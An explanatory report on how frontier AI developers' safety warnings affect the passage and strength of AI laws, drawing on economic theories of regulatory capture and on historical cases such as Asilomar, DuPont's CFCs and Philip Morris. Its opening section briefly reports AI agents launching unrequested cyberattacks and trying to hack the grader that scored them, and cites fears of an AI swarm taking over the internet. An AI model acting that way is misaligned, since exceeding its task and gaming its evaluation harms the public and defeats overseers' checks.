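# How AI developers' safety warnings affect the passage and strength of AI regulation

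## What is safety framing, and how can its effect on law be judged?

The companies that train the most capable AI models, known as frontier developers, have warned for several years that those models could cause catastrophes. In 2023 the heads of the major ones signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI on a level with pandemics and nuclear war, as Lennard recalls in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (2026). Some also ask governments for regulation. California, other US states and the European Union have since passed laws that apply to frontier developers, but Congress has not. People disagree about whether the warnings sped up those laws or held them back, and whether they made the final rules tougher or softer. They also disagree about whether restraining the leading companies just moves the work to domestic or foreign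 rivals.

People interpreted one warning from September 2026 in sharply different ways. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote that developers must slow the rate at which they improve their models. His first reason was that AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. His second was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, in which a swarm of AI agents carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for and tried to hack the grader that scored their work. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers. He proposed starting with outside evaluators who would have an employee's access to each frontier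 developer, which Anthropic promised to allow at once. Companies in democracies would then adopt common standards and speed limits, and coordination with authoritarian governments would follow.

On November 30 Amodei outlined a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). According to VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, it includes independent audits, a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model may help develop the next one, and government power to block training or release. Their column ends by suggesting that maybe people should believe the companies. David Sacks, who helps lead President Trump's council of science advisers, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that come to serve the regulated industry instead of the public. He wrote that big laboratories could absorb the fixed costs but the many makers of small custom models could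 not. Serazio (2026), who studies media at Boston College, had meanwhile read the autumn's warnings as advertising in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, because they imply that a machine able to end civilization can also handle office email. He does not think this makes the fear fake.

### What counts as safety framing

A developer uses safety framing when it presents AI chiefly as a source of serious danger that someone must test, contain or slow down. Warnings from departing employees or professors do not represent a company's position. For example, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026 and wrote in a post that the pursuit of superintelligence was "gambling with our lives", but he was not stating the company's position. Such warnings may also influence lawmakers, which makes it harder to isolate the effect of the companies' own warnings.

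Companies make two other arguments about regulation, both of which usually favor lighter rules. The first is that regulation stifles innovation. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of the Senate's 2023 and 2024 AI hearings, finds this argument in the testimony of IBM's Christina Montgomery, who asked for "precision regulation" of particular uses of AI and no rules on the technology itself. The second is that regulation will let a rival country win. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) gives several examples, including a warning in Mark Zuckerberg's talking points for a 2018 Senate appearance that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies.

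In practice, developers mix these arguments. Amodei proposes speed limits in the same essay in which he writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* treats Anthropic's way of talking about safety as itself a race argument that encourages acceleration. It therefore makes more sense to classify each argument separately, along with the legal change the speaker wants, than to label a whole company or essay.

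### Where a company can act on a bill

In Congress, and with small differences in nearly every US state, a member introduces a bill and it goes to a committee, which may hold hearings and rewrite the text. Most bills go no further. If both chambers pass identical wording, the president or governor signs or vetoes it, and overriding a veto takes a large majority (two thirds of each chamber in Congress). An agency or an attorney general then enforces the law, often after writing more detailed rules. In the European Union, the Commission, the EU's executive, drafts the proposal. The European Parliament and the member states' governments amend it and must both agree, and there is no presidential veto.

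A company can act at each of these stages. Before a bill exists, it can use an essay or testimony to influence which problems lawmakers take up, which political scientists call agenda-setting. At the drafting stage, it can offer finished text. Curi reports in *Washington's message to AI execs* (2026) that Anthropic put forward its own AI safety bill in October 2026. *Regulating AI* (2026), a study of reports by US state legislative committees, found that industry voices carried disproportionate weight in committee work and that the option of slowing or refusing AI was largely absent. So a developer may call for a slowdown in public while the advice that reaches committees omits that option. When a bill reaches a governor, a private letter can have a large effect because one person decides.

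Developers' influence continues after a law is signed, when officials write guidance and auditors start work. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) points out that regulatory capture can happen without corruption, through a company's greater expertise or through people who move between the regulator and the industry. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argues that Amodei's embedded evaluators, who would do the same analysis as Anthropic's staff for a fifth of the pay, will eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic. Amodei models the idea on bank supervisors, but they have government authority.

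In the United States, support for a federal safety law can amount to support for looser regulation overall, depending on what the states already require. This is because of preemption: a valid federal law overrides state laws that conflict with it, and Congress can also bar the states from regulating a whole field. A federal rule may be a floor, which leaves states free to require more, or a ceiling, which voids anything stricter. In 2025 Amodei publicly opposed a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, but Anthropic's October 2026 draft contained preemption. Curi notes that Anthropic says it opposes preemption unless rigorous federal rules exist.

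### Six measures of a rule's strength

Passage refers to whether and how quickly a proposed rule becomes binding, and strength refers to how much the rule then requires. Most of the debate is about six questions.

| Question | Weaker answer | Stronger answer |
|---|---|---|
| Whom does the rule cover? | A few developers, or a threshold that a company can stay under | Every developer whose models could cause the harm |
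| What must they do? | Publish a safety policy of their own choosing | Meet set standards for testing, security and incident reports |
| Who checks? | The company reports on itself | A regulator or outside auditor with access to models and records |
| Can anyone block a model? | No | Yes, before release or during training |
| What are the penalties? | None, or fines that are small beside revenue | Fines or liability large enough to change decisions |
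| Does it override other rules? | It voids stricter state or local laws | It leaves them standing |

Researchers who grade AI rules ask several of the same questions. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) scores enforcement from no mechanisms or penalties up to a full range of penalties, and scores legal force separately, from strategy papers up to statutes. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) records the metric behind each threshold, who bears each duty, and whether the text uses "must" or "should". The distinction between "must" and "should" comes before the other six questions. For example, the leading laboratories signed a voluntary accord at the White House on September 29, 2026. It does not count as passage, however demanding its wording, because it is not legally binding.

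A bill can be strong on one point and weak on another, so the six answers do not add up to a single score. Amodei's November outline would rank high on checking and blocking. The October draft combined safety provisions with preemption and defined a catastrophic incident as one that causes 50 or more deaths. That definition drew a backlash, although state laws in California and elsewhere also define catastrophe in terms of deaths. When a duty depends on such a definition, raising the death threshold narrows the duty.

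Coverage is the hardest point to judge. Sacks's objection depends on small companies having to pay for compliance. A law that exempts them answers the objection but is weaker on the first measure. Safety advocates have long pointed to the risks of small models that anyone can download and alter. A strong rule may also be a bad one. Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, favors a national transparency rule but argues in Reason's *This AI Company Wants Washington To Keep Its Competitors Off the Market* that 50 state versions could make models harder to understand.

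### Why cause is hard to show

If a state passes a strict law a few months after a developer's warning, the warning may have caused the law, or something else may have caused both. Amodei says the cyberattacks by AI agents prompted his essay, and those attacks could have alarmed legislators without it. Lennard observes that the executives spoke up just as opposition to data centers and to AI in classrooms was growing across party lines. The prospect of regulation can also cause the warnings, since a company that expects regulation has good reason to start warning in order to get a say in the rules. Nobody can observe what Congress would do if the essay had not appeared in the autumn of 2026.

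A failure to pass laws is no easier to interpret. Eleven weeks after the first essay, VandeHei and Allen counted no new laws and no real enforcement. But federal bills seldom pass that quickly, and two days after the essay came out, Basu (2026), in *Washington's AI paralysis*, had called consensus on federal AI rules "almost unimaginable this year". PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) also described the warnings as running into "political intransigence". Congress's inaction is consistent with the warnings having done nothing, having helped produce the voluntary accord, or having annoyed the people they were supposed to persuade.

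Much of the evidence is also not public. US lobbyists must file quarterly reports listing their clients, the money involved and the bills they worked on, but they don't have to disclose which side the client took or what wording it wanted.

Survey experiments can show whether a warning changes people's opinions, which is one step by which it could affect law. Researchers show the warning to a randomly chosen group and something else to the rest, then compare their answers. Because the groups are random, a clear difference between them can be attributed to what they read. Such an experiment cannot establish whether a senator would act on the change in opinion, and the effect may fade within days or disappear once people hear opposing arguments.

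Studies of documents examine real politics. Transcripts and committee reports show which arguments reached the record and who made them, and comparing drafts of a bill shows what legislators added or cut. But these studies miss private conversations such as phone calls, and an argument made in a hearing may not have persuaded anyone.

Process tracing, in which a researcher reconstructs the history of one bill step by step, comes closest to showing cause. The researcher compares successive drafts with dated letters and looks for facts that would be expected under one explanation but not the others. If a sponsor cuts a clause days after a company objects, adopts the company's wording and gives the objection as the reason, that is strong evidence that the company influenced the bill. The evidence is much weaker if universities and startups had made the same complaint. Even a convincing history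 covers only one bill, and researchers tend to choose famous ones.

### The main positions

Some hold that the warnings are sincere and that they help. Amodei argues that openness about risk improves public oversight and pushes competitors toward safer practice. The fullest defense of the warnings' sincerity is Alexander's *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026). Researchers with no stake in the big companies also worry. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, over half saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. Amodei himself was debating the dangers of superintelligence in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. This is good evidence about motive, because his concern could not have begun as a way to protect Anthropic's market share. It does not show whether a given bill is well drafted or whom it favors.

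A second group sees self-interest in the warnings, though its members want different things. Reason, a libertarian magazine, argued in 2025 that Amodei's preferred rules would shut out competitors and slow innovation. Constantin's *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (2026) reports that Sacks told the companies in September to slow down if they wished but to stop asking for an antitrust waiver or an approval process. Sacks thinks product liability and market pressure already discipline them. From the left, Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) describes the talk of extinction as a demand for investment and says it has not hurt business. AI stocks did fall for some days during the September warnings, which is weak evidence against that reading. Karpf accepts that Amodei is sincere but objects that every proposal in the essay benefits Anthropic.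 Noah's *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI* (2026) also supports regulation, but not regulation designed by Anthropic and OpenAI.

Other critics think the warnings do harm whatever the motive. Lennard argues that talk of extinction is a convenient way to avoid known harms, such as those from data centers and military AI. Bender, Hanna and Muldowney (2026), in *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism*, call the evidence for the catastrophic scenarios thin or nonexistent, and think "doomers" and "boosters" both believe that powerful autonomous AI is inevitable. Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, fears that repeated alarms leave the public unsure what to believe. Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, wrote to Amodei to complain about "panic-inducing commentary", and Curi concludes from conversations with lawmakers and White House advisers that talk of global catastrophe is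 making a complicated debate impossible. If Lennard is right, the laws that pass are likely to address catastrophic risk and neglect everyday harms, whereas if Curi's sources are right, Congress will struggle to pass laws on either.

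## Why would a company ask for rules on itself?

Companies usually complain about regulation, so when one asks for it, people wonder what it stands to gain. Economists have proposed several answers since the 1970s. Each implies something different about which bills a company will support and which clauses it will fight over.

### Rules that keep competitors out

The best-known answer comes from the economist George Stigler. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), he argued that industries are usually regulated because they want to be, and that the rules mostly serve them. Because a government can force people to do things and a company cannot, an industry may want to use that power to get a cash subsidy, keep out new companies, hold back substitutes for its product, or fix prices.

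Of these, a cash subsidy has the drawback of drawing in new companies that want a share. In Stigler's example, limits on imported oil were costing Americans $5 billion or more a year in higher prices, although $2.5 billion in cash would have been worth as much to the refiners. He thought refiners preferred the limits because they would have had to share the cash with every new refinery. He expected any industry with enough political power to try to control the entry of new companies. An industry can succeed at this in a democracy because a few companies each have a lot at stake and can pay for lobbying and campaigns, while each voter loses too little to study the question.

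This theory predicts that leading AI developers will support licenses that newcomers struggle to get. It also predicts that they will want limits on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because customers can use these instead of a paid service. Finally, it predicts that they will ask for a grandfather clause, which exempts products already on the market.

Stigler overstated his case. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out that companies often fight regulation and lose. The United States also deregulated airlines and trucking within about ten years of Stigler's article, even though the old rules had kept competitors out. His evidence was thin too. He found that states where railroads carried freight only short distances set stricter weight limits on trucks. Trucks compete best on short routes, so he concluded that the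 limits protected the railroads. But states with long rail hauls may have allowed heavier trucks because they were sparsely populated, so the trucks endangered fewer people.

Carrigan and Coglianese add that Stigler assumed the industry's interest conflicted with the public's without showing that it did. Critics of AI companies sometimes do the same. Karpf may be right that every proposal in Amodei's essay benefits Anthropic, but that does not make the proposals bad for everyone else.

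### Moral and commercial allies

*Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), by Bruce Yandle, then executive director of the Federal Trade Commission, describes how a single rule can attract both principled and self-interested supporters. The title refers to laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaigned for these laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, gained because their legal competitors had to close. A politician could accept money from the bootleggers while using the Baptists' moral arguments to justify the laws.

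Bootleggers care more about the details of a rule than about its purpose. They would support a ban on selling alcohol on Sundays but not a ban on drinking it, as Yandle wrote in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999). His best example is the 1977 Clean Air Act, which required new coal-fired power plants to install scrubbers, devices that remove sulfur from smoke, even if they burned clean coal. Most environmental groups were pleased. Producers of dirty coal in the eastern United States were pleased too, because power companies now had less reason to buy cleaner coal from the West.

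Yandle lists some signs of such an alliance, including rules that prescribe a particular technology instead of a result and rules that are tougher on new plants than on old ones. The AI equivalents would be a bill that requires the exact tests a leading developer already runs, or one that exempts existing models.

A developer that argues for a rule on safety grounds can be both Baptist and bootlegger, because it makes the moral argument and may also profit from the rule. Yandle saw something similar after the 1997 Kyoto climate agreement, when corn growers defended the ethanol subsidy as a way to slow global warming. The alliance works even if nobody is lying, and an AI company may believe its moral argument just as the Baptists believed theirs.

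### Costs that fall harder on rivals

Steven Salop and David Scheffman described a narrower strategy in their 1983 article *Raising Rivals' Costs*. A company can profit from a rule that raises its own costs if the rule raises its rivals' costs by more. Suppose small companies set the market price, and a rule adds $3 to their cost of serving a customer but only $1 to a large company's. The price can then rise by up to $3, and the large company earns up to $2 more per customer. It does not need to drive anyone out of business, and it avoids the losses of a price war.

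Regulation often has this effect because much of its cost is fixed. Writing a safety policy, hiring an auditor and filing reports may cost about the same for a company with a thousand customers as for one with a hundred million. The table uses invented figures for a hypothetical law that costs each developer it covers $5 million a year. The first version of the law covers every developer, and the second exempts those with revenue below $200 million.

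| Developer | Yearly revenue | Cost if everyone is covered | Cost with the exemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | $10 billion | $5 million (0.05% of revenue) | $5 million (0.05%) |
| Medium | $250 million | $5 million (2%) | $5 million (2%) |
| Small | $50 million | $5 million (10%) | $0 |

If the law covers everyone, the small developer loses a tenth of its revenue, which would turn an 8% profit margin into a loss. The large developer would barely be affected. Critics call this kind of barrier a moat, and Sacks bases his objection to Amodei's plan on it. Reason extended its own charge against Amodei to OpenAI's Sam Altman, who had also called for oversight.

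With the exemption, the large developer pays $5 million that the small one does not, so the law slightly favors the small one instead. A large company that wanted the law to protect it from startups would fight the exemption. But accepting it is only a small sacrifice, because the cost is still just 0.05% of revenue.

The large developer also keeps its cost advantage over the medium one, which pays 40 times as large a share of its revenue. A growing startup would face a new cost of 2.5% of revenue once its revenue reached $200 million. So the exemption protects the smallest companies but not the mid-sized ones, which are more likely to threaten the leaders soon.

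Exemptions of this kind fit even Stigler's theory. He noticed that small companies tend to do better in politics than in the market. For example, under the oil import program, the smallest refineries received quotas equal to 11.4% of the oil they processed each day, while the largest received 3.8%.

How long an exemption lasts depends on how the law defines it. Dean Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, warns that a threshold based on the features of a model will cover more and more companies, because ordinary models will soon match today's frontier models. Smaller companies that cannot comply would then come under the law without a vote to include them. Ball would regulate the company instead of the model. A revenue threshold does this but may miss a small company with a dangerous model.

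### Rules that replace something stricter

An exemption for small developers does not stop a large company from seeking weak rules. Suppose the large developer in the example expects to spend $15 million a year complying with state laws and $40 million a year on damages from lawsuits. A federal law that cost it $5 million a year, voided the state laws and barred the lawsuits would save it $50 million a year. The small developer could remain exempt from the federal law and be no worse off. Anyone who looked only for harm to competitors would find nothing wrong, because the losers would be members of the public whom the state laws protected or who could have sued.

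Companies may also support a weak rule to prevent a strong one. Suppose a strict law would cost a developer $100 million a year and has a 40% chance of passing, so its expected cost is $40 million a year. If a weak law costing $10 million a year cut that chance to 10%, the expected total would fall to $20 million. The developer would then support the weak law even though it would rather have no law. Voluntary measures can serve the same purpose. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) cites legal scholar Kate Klonick's finding that social media companies began removing posts partly to forestall government regulation.

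The strategy fails if the weak law leads to a stronger one. Lawmakers may decide they have dealt with AI and move on, or they may use the new reports and staff to justify tougher rules. People who want strict rules therefore face a hard choice about whether to support weak ones. In *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations?*, MichaelDickens (2026) wants an international ban on superintelligent AI until someone can prove it safe. He still thinks weak rules could reduce the risk of extinction in the meantime, though he also sees downsides.

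The wish for a single national rule is easier to understand. State lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150 (Curl and Rozenshtein 2026, *Mapping AI Policy*). The bills range from deepfakes to rogue AI, so most would not apply to a frontier developer's safety testing, but a company still has to read them. A national rule would save money even if it were as strict as the toughest state law. So a request for preemption doesn't by itself show that a company wants weak rules.

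The state laws that a national rule would replace matter more. In a 2025 post that Reason quoted, Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, which opposes heavy regulation of new technology, said the real choice was between a federal minimum that required only transparency and state laws with audits, liability and even criminal penalties. Only a federal ceiling, not a minimum, would spare companies those state rules, and a ceiling that required only transparency would be much weaker than the laws it replaced.

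Lawsuits give companies a further reason to prefer a statute. Yandle observed that polluting industries disliked the common law, the rules that judges develop case by case, because judges were unpredictable and sometimes shut polluters down. Under Ball's proposal for AI, developers could volunteer for checks by government-authorized private bodies, and those that met a heightened standard of care would be protected from lawsuits over users' misuse of their models. Whether the public gained would depend on how demanding the standard was and how often the blocked lawsuits would have succeeded.

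### When a company cannot afford to be careful alone

A company may also ask for rules because it is worried about its product but would be at a disadvantage if it acted alone. Testing a model for dangerous abilities costs money and delays its release, so a rival that skips the tests can reach customers first. The careful company must then cut back on testing or lose business, and if it loses enough, it will have less influence over how anyone builds AI. A law that required both companies to run the same tests would remove that disadvantage.

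In the car industry, for example, Ford promoted safety in 1956 and sold seat belts for an extra $9, but the campaign gave it no competitive edge, as Arbel (2026) recounts in *Catalytic Regulation*. Henry Ford II is said to have grumbled about the executive in charge, "McNamara is selling safety, but Chevrolet is selling cars." Yet three years later Volvo let its competitors use its three-point seat belt, and Arbel does not think that was reckless. So safety does not always lose sales. A later section covers formal race models of whether an AI company that holds back would fall behind its rivals.

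Developers could try to agree on safety measures without a law, but agreements between competitors risk breaking antitrust law. Ball notes that even sharing safety information could cause legal trouble unless a third party handles it. An agreement would also be hard to enforce, since each company would be tempted to cheat.

This theory predicts that a company will want the law to cover every developer whose models could cause serious harm. The company would also want outsiders to check compliance, because otherwise it would have to trust its rivals' promises. But a company that wanted to raise its rivals' costs would also ask for broad coverage.

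### How a weak rule can backfire

Even companies with no concern for the public may want strict rules, and some weak rules can make products less safe. Both results come from a game-theory model in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025). In the model, a developer makes a general-purpose AI system and another company adapts it for a particular use, such as summarizing doctors' notes. A regulator first sets a minimum level of safety for one or both of them. The developer then decides how much to invest in safety, and the second company sees the result and decides how much to add. The two companies share the revenue, but if either walks away, both earn nothing.

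In the simplest version of the model, *d* is the level of safety the developer reaches, and *f* is the final level after the application company's work. Revenue equals *f* because customers pay more for a safer product. The companies split this revenue equally, and each one's cost is the square of the safety it adds. The developer therefore earns *f*/2 − *d*², and the application company earns *f*/2 − (*f* − *d*)².

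With no regulation, each company does best by contributing 0.25. Final safety is 0.50 and each earns 0.1875.

Now suppose the regulator requires the application company, but not the developer, to deliver a product with safety of at least 0.40. The product already exceeds this minimum, but the rule lets the developer invest nothing and leave the application company to meet it alone. The application company would do so, because earning 0.04 is still better than walking away. The developer would earn 0.20, more than before, because it has no costs. So it stops investing, and final safety falls from 0.50 to 0.40. With these numbers, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.50 has the same effect. Below 0.375, revenue is too low for the developer to gain by changing its plans.

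Laufer and colleagues prove that a minimum of this kind exists for any revenue split that gives each company a share. In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, Laufer compares such a minimum to a law that makes restaurants inspect their ingredients but places no duty on suppliers, who may then become careless. In a later version of the paper, Laufer and colleagues found that the problem does not arise when the rule applies only to the developer.

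Stricter rules on both companies can leave everyone better off. If the developer must reach 0.50 and the final product must reach 1.00, safety doubles and each company earns 0.25 instead of 0.1875. The companies could not achieve this with a promise, because once the developer had invested, the application company would earn more by adding only 0.25. A law makes the promise believable. Laufer and colleagues suggest this may help explain why real companies call for regulation.

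The developer would do better still if a strict rule applied only to its customer. If only the application company had to meet a minimum of 1.00, the developer would get about 0.41 under the formulas and the application company would get nothing. We can therefore infer little from a developer's support for a strict law unless we know who has to comply. IBM asked the Senate for rules on uses of AI and none on the technology itself, which would likewise place the duties downstream.

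The model has only one developer, so it cannot show whether a rule protects leading companies from competitors. It also assumes that customers pay for safety, whereas the victims of a cyberattack or an engineered disease might never have bought the product. It treats safety as a single quantity that either company can supply, although Laufer's article notes that application companies cannot easily find the flaws they inherit from the underlying AI model. Finally, it assumes that the regulator enforces its rules strictly and that nobody lobbies it.

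A "weak" rule here is one that sets a minimum at or below the level of safety that companies would reach anyway. A law that requires developers to publish safety policies may be weak in the ordinary sense without creating this incentive. Laufer says the model does not measure the effect of any existing law.

### Telling the motives apart

Nobody can observe a company's motives directly, but the theories predict different positions on particular clauses. The table shows the position one would expect from a company with only one aim.

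| Clause | Aim: shut out rivals | Aim: keep rules light | Aim: make every developer careful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exemption for small developers | Opposes it | Has little reason to object | Accepts it unless small developers have dangerous models |
| Independent audits | Supports them if they cost rivals more | Prefers to report on itself | Supports them, even if it cannot choose the auditor |
| Liability for harm | Supports it if rivals are less able to pay or insure | Asks for protection from lawsuits | Supports it or proposes another serious penalty |
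| Power to block a model | Supports it for newcomers | Opposes it | Supports it for its own models too |
| Preemption of state laws | Opposes it if state laws hurt rivals more | Wants it, even with weak federal rules | Accepts it only with strong federal rules |

Support for mandatory audits is weak evidence of sincerity if the company already pays for similar ones, since the law would cost it little. Support for a power to block models is stronger evidence if the power covers the company's own next model and has no grandfather clause. Amodei's November outline includes such a power, and a company that only wanted light rules would have no reason to propose it. The preemption in Anthropic's October draft is harder to interpret because its value as evidence depends on how the federal rules compare with the state laws they would void.

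A company's opposition to a clause is weaker evidence of its motives than its support for a costly one. A company that sincerely wants strong rules may still reject a liability clause because it thinks courts would apply it badly. One clue is what the company proposes instead. A company that proposes larger fines or more intrusive audits probably objects to the method, while one that proposes nothing is more likely to object to the cost.

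The timing of a company's lobbying can also help show its motive. A company that backs a weak bill to stop a strict one should lose interest once the strict bill dies, whereas a company that wants the protection for its own sake should keep lobbying and object when legislators remove clauses that would have bound it. Public essays are a poor guide to motive, so the most useful records are the amendments a company requests while legislators can still change the wording, which a later section examines.

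## What happened when other industries asked for rules?

AI companies' private lobbying is mostly hidden, but historians know more about some older industries that asked for regulation. For example, lawsuits forced the cigarette maker Philip Morris to release internal memos, and patent records show when chemical companies began serious work on replacing a harmful product. The four cases below are famous, and each resembles AI in some way, so they cannot show how often such requests lead to strong laws. Other cases, such as the railroads in the 1880s and mortgage lenders in 2007 that Barker describes in *Thank You for Regulating* (2009), might give a different picture.

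### Biologists and recombinant DNA

In July 1974 a group of leading molecular biologists asked colleagues around the world to suspend some experiments with recombinant DNA, which is made by joining pieces of DNA from different sources. They feared that altered bacteria might escape and spread disease, although no accident had happened. In February 1975 some 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference center in California and agreed that most of the work could resume with safety precautions.

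The biologists preferred rules from their funders to a new law. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which pays for much of American medical research, issued guidelines that banned some experiments and set precautions for the rest. The guidelines bound federally funded laboratories but not private companies.

The warning also had an effect the biologists had not wanted. Time's *Doomsday* reported that newspapers had paid little attention to the subject before Asilomar but ran scare headlines afterward, and that Senator Edward Kennedy held his first hearings two months later. Members of Congress eventually introduced 16 bills. According to Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*, Kennedy's bill would have created a federal commission to license and inspect laboratories and fine scientists up to $10,000 a day for each violation.

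By then, new findings had convinced some of the people who had raised the alarm that the work was safe, and they lobbied against the strictest provisions, as Sullivan reported at the time in *Legislative the Laboratories*. They also worried that a federal law would leave towns and states free to go further. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, the city council had persuaded Harvard and MIT to pause some experiments while a citizens' board studied them. The council let the work resume in February 1977 under rules only slightly stricter than the NIH's.

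Harvard still wanted Congress to override local rules. The Harvard Crimson reported that the university withdrew its support for one House bill after an amendment softened the language on federal standards. A committee chairman then asked a Harvard lobbyist to draft another bill.

Congress passed none of the 16 bills. Legislators, the White House, the NIH and most scientists agreed that the guidelines should cover private laboratories too, but they could not settle the details, including preemption. Companies avoided a binding federal law, but the biologists gained most, because they could continue their research under guidelines that scientists had helped shape and that the NIH began to relax in late 1978.

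The biologists' original warning was probably sincere, since it delayed their own work and they had no product to protect. Their later lobbying against Kennedy's bill is harder to interpret, because reassuring evidence had appeared but they were also eager to get on with their research, and either would have led them to oppose it.

### DuPont and the ozone layer

Manufacturers once used chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 two chemists proposed that CFCs were destroying the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. DuPont, the largest producer, said the science was too weak to justify broad restrictions. *Ethics of Du Pont's CFC Strategy* (Smith, 1998) recounts that the company promised to stop production if credible evidence showed a threat to health, but led the industry's opposition to further controls until 1986.

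British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. The following year DuPont publicly supported an international limit on CFCs, but it wanted to hold production near its current level rather than cut it. The Montreal Protocol, signed in September 1987, went further and required industrialized countries to halve production and use by 1998. It also restricted trade in CFCs with countries outside the treaty to keep producers from moving there, according to the Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol*.

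DuPont resisted anything stricter for only a few more months. In February 1988, after senators asked it to stop making CFCs, it replied that severe cuts would be "unwarranted, counterproductive and irresponsible". In March a scientific panel reported that ozone was already thinning over the northern hemisphere, and within days DuPont called for a complete phase-out. The Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers* called the reversal dramatic. Falkner (2005) argues in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* that it split the industry and gave governments room to tighten the treaty. In 1990 governments agreed to end CFC production by 2000. The treaty has since halted 99% of the world's production of ozone-depleting chemicals, according to *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (2018).

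Historians disagree about why DuPont changed sides. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) emphasizes profit. CFCs had become a cheap commodity with thin margins, while DuPont expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much and knew that few rivals had the skill to make them. Customers would not pay those prices while CFCs remained available, so DuPont needed governments to create a market for substitutes by restricting CFCs.

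Ted Parson, who wrote a history of the ozone negotiations, disagrees. In a reply in Grist (2011), he says that DuPont supported mild limits in 1986 because of the science and that substitutes had nothing to do with it. DuPont had dropped its research on substitutes around 1980, and the industry protested loudly when negotiators proposed 50% cuts. Parson traces the story of a secret DuPont breakthrough to a 1993 article whose authors had interviewed executives at ICI, a British competitor.

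*Induced innovation and international environmental agreements* (Dugoua, 2021) tests whether substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals were ready before the Montreal Protocol was signed in 1987. It compares patents that mentioned any of 14 possible substitutes with patents on chemicals that had similar industrial uses but no link to ozone. After 1987, patents on the substitutes rose by about 400% relative to the comparison group, or about 135% under a second statistical method. The increase was gradual, whereas one would expect a burst of patents right after the signing if companies had been hiding finished inventions.

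This is good evidence against a secret breakthrough. It weakens Maxwell and Briscoe's main argument less, because DuPont could have had no finished product and still expected to develop one before its competitors. Dugoua also suggests why a modest treaty could lead to a strict one. The first limits pushed companies to do research, which lowered the expected cost of the next limits and made them easier for governments and industry to accept.

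The large CFC producers gained at the expense of small ones, especially in developing countries, but less than they had hoped. Congress taxed their windfall profits and limited some of the substitutes. Electronics companies, which had used a CFC to clean circuit boards, found ways to do without the chemical industry's products altogether.

### Philip Morris and the Food and Drug Administration

In 1996 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) claimed the power to regulate cigarettes. Philip Morris and four other manufacturers sued, and in March 2000 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress had never given the agency that power. By then Philip Morris had already decided to ask for FDA regulation. It had also begun to admit publicly that smoking was addictive and caused cancer, while insisting that informed adults had a right to take the risk.

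McDaniel and Malone, in *Understanding Philip Morris's pursuit of US government regulation of tobacco* (2005), used about 3,000 of the company's internal documents to find out why it supported regulation by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). They conclude that it mainly wanted to repair its image, which was hurting its share price, political influence and staff morale. In a company poll, the share of adults with an unfavorable view of Philip Morris fell from 50% to 35% when they learned that it supported FDA regulation. The company also thought regulation was inevitable and expected milder terms from a Republican Congress than from a future Democratic one.

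Philip Morris's lawyers wrote model legislation. When a senator's staff drafted a bill to repeal a federal clause that blocked some lawsuits against the tobacco industry, the company's chief lobbyist told them it would do everything in its power to kill the bill. In 2001 the company publicly kept its distance from a House bill while its public relations firm apparently prepared talking points for the sponsor.

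The table compares the law Congress passed in June 2009 with what Philip Morris wanted in about 2001. It draws on McDaniel and Malone's account and on *Compromise or Capitulation?*, a review of the law by Glantz, Barnes and Eubanks (2009). *Smokers' reactions to FDA regulation of tobacco products* is the source for the ban on "light" labels.

| Issue | What Philip Morris wanted | What the 2009 law did |
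|---|---|---|
| Nicotine | No FDA power to eliminate it | Let the FDA reduce it, but not to zero |
| Warnings | Text only, on 25% of the pack | Required large warnings with pictures |
| "Light" and similar labels | Keep them | Banned them |
| Advertising | Limits only where children would see it | Gave the FDA and the states wider powers to restrict it |
| State rules on the product itself | No known demand in 2001 | Overrode them, except on fire safety |

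Philip Morris lost on several points it had fought for, and the law gave a regulator real powers. But the law's grandfather clause exempted products on sale by February 15, 2007 from the approval that new products needed. Glantz and colleagues argue that even a perfect law would have helped Philip Morris, because regulation tends to preserve the existing market, which Philip Morris led. They also complain that the law's terms dated from years of Republican dominance and that health groups did not reopen them after the 2008 election.

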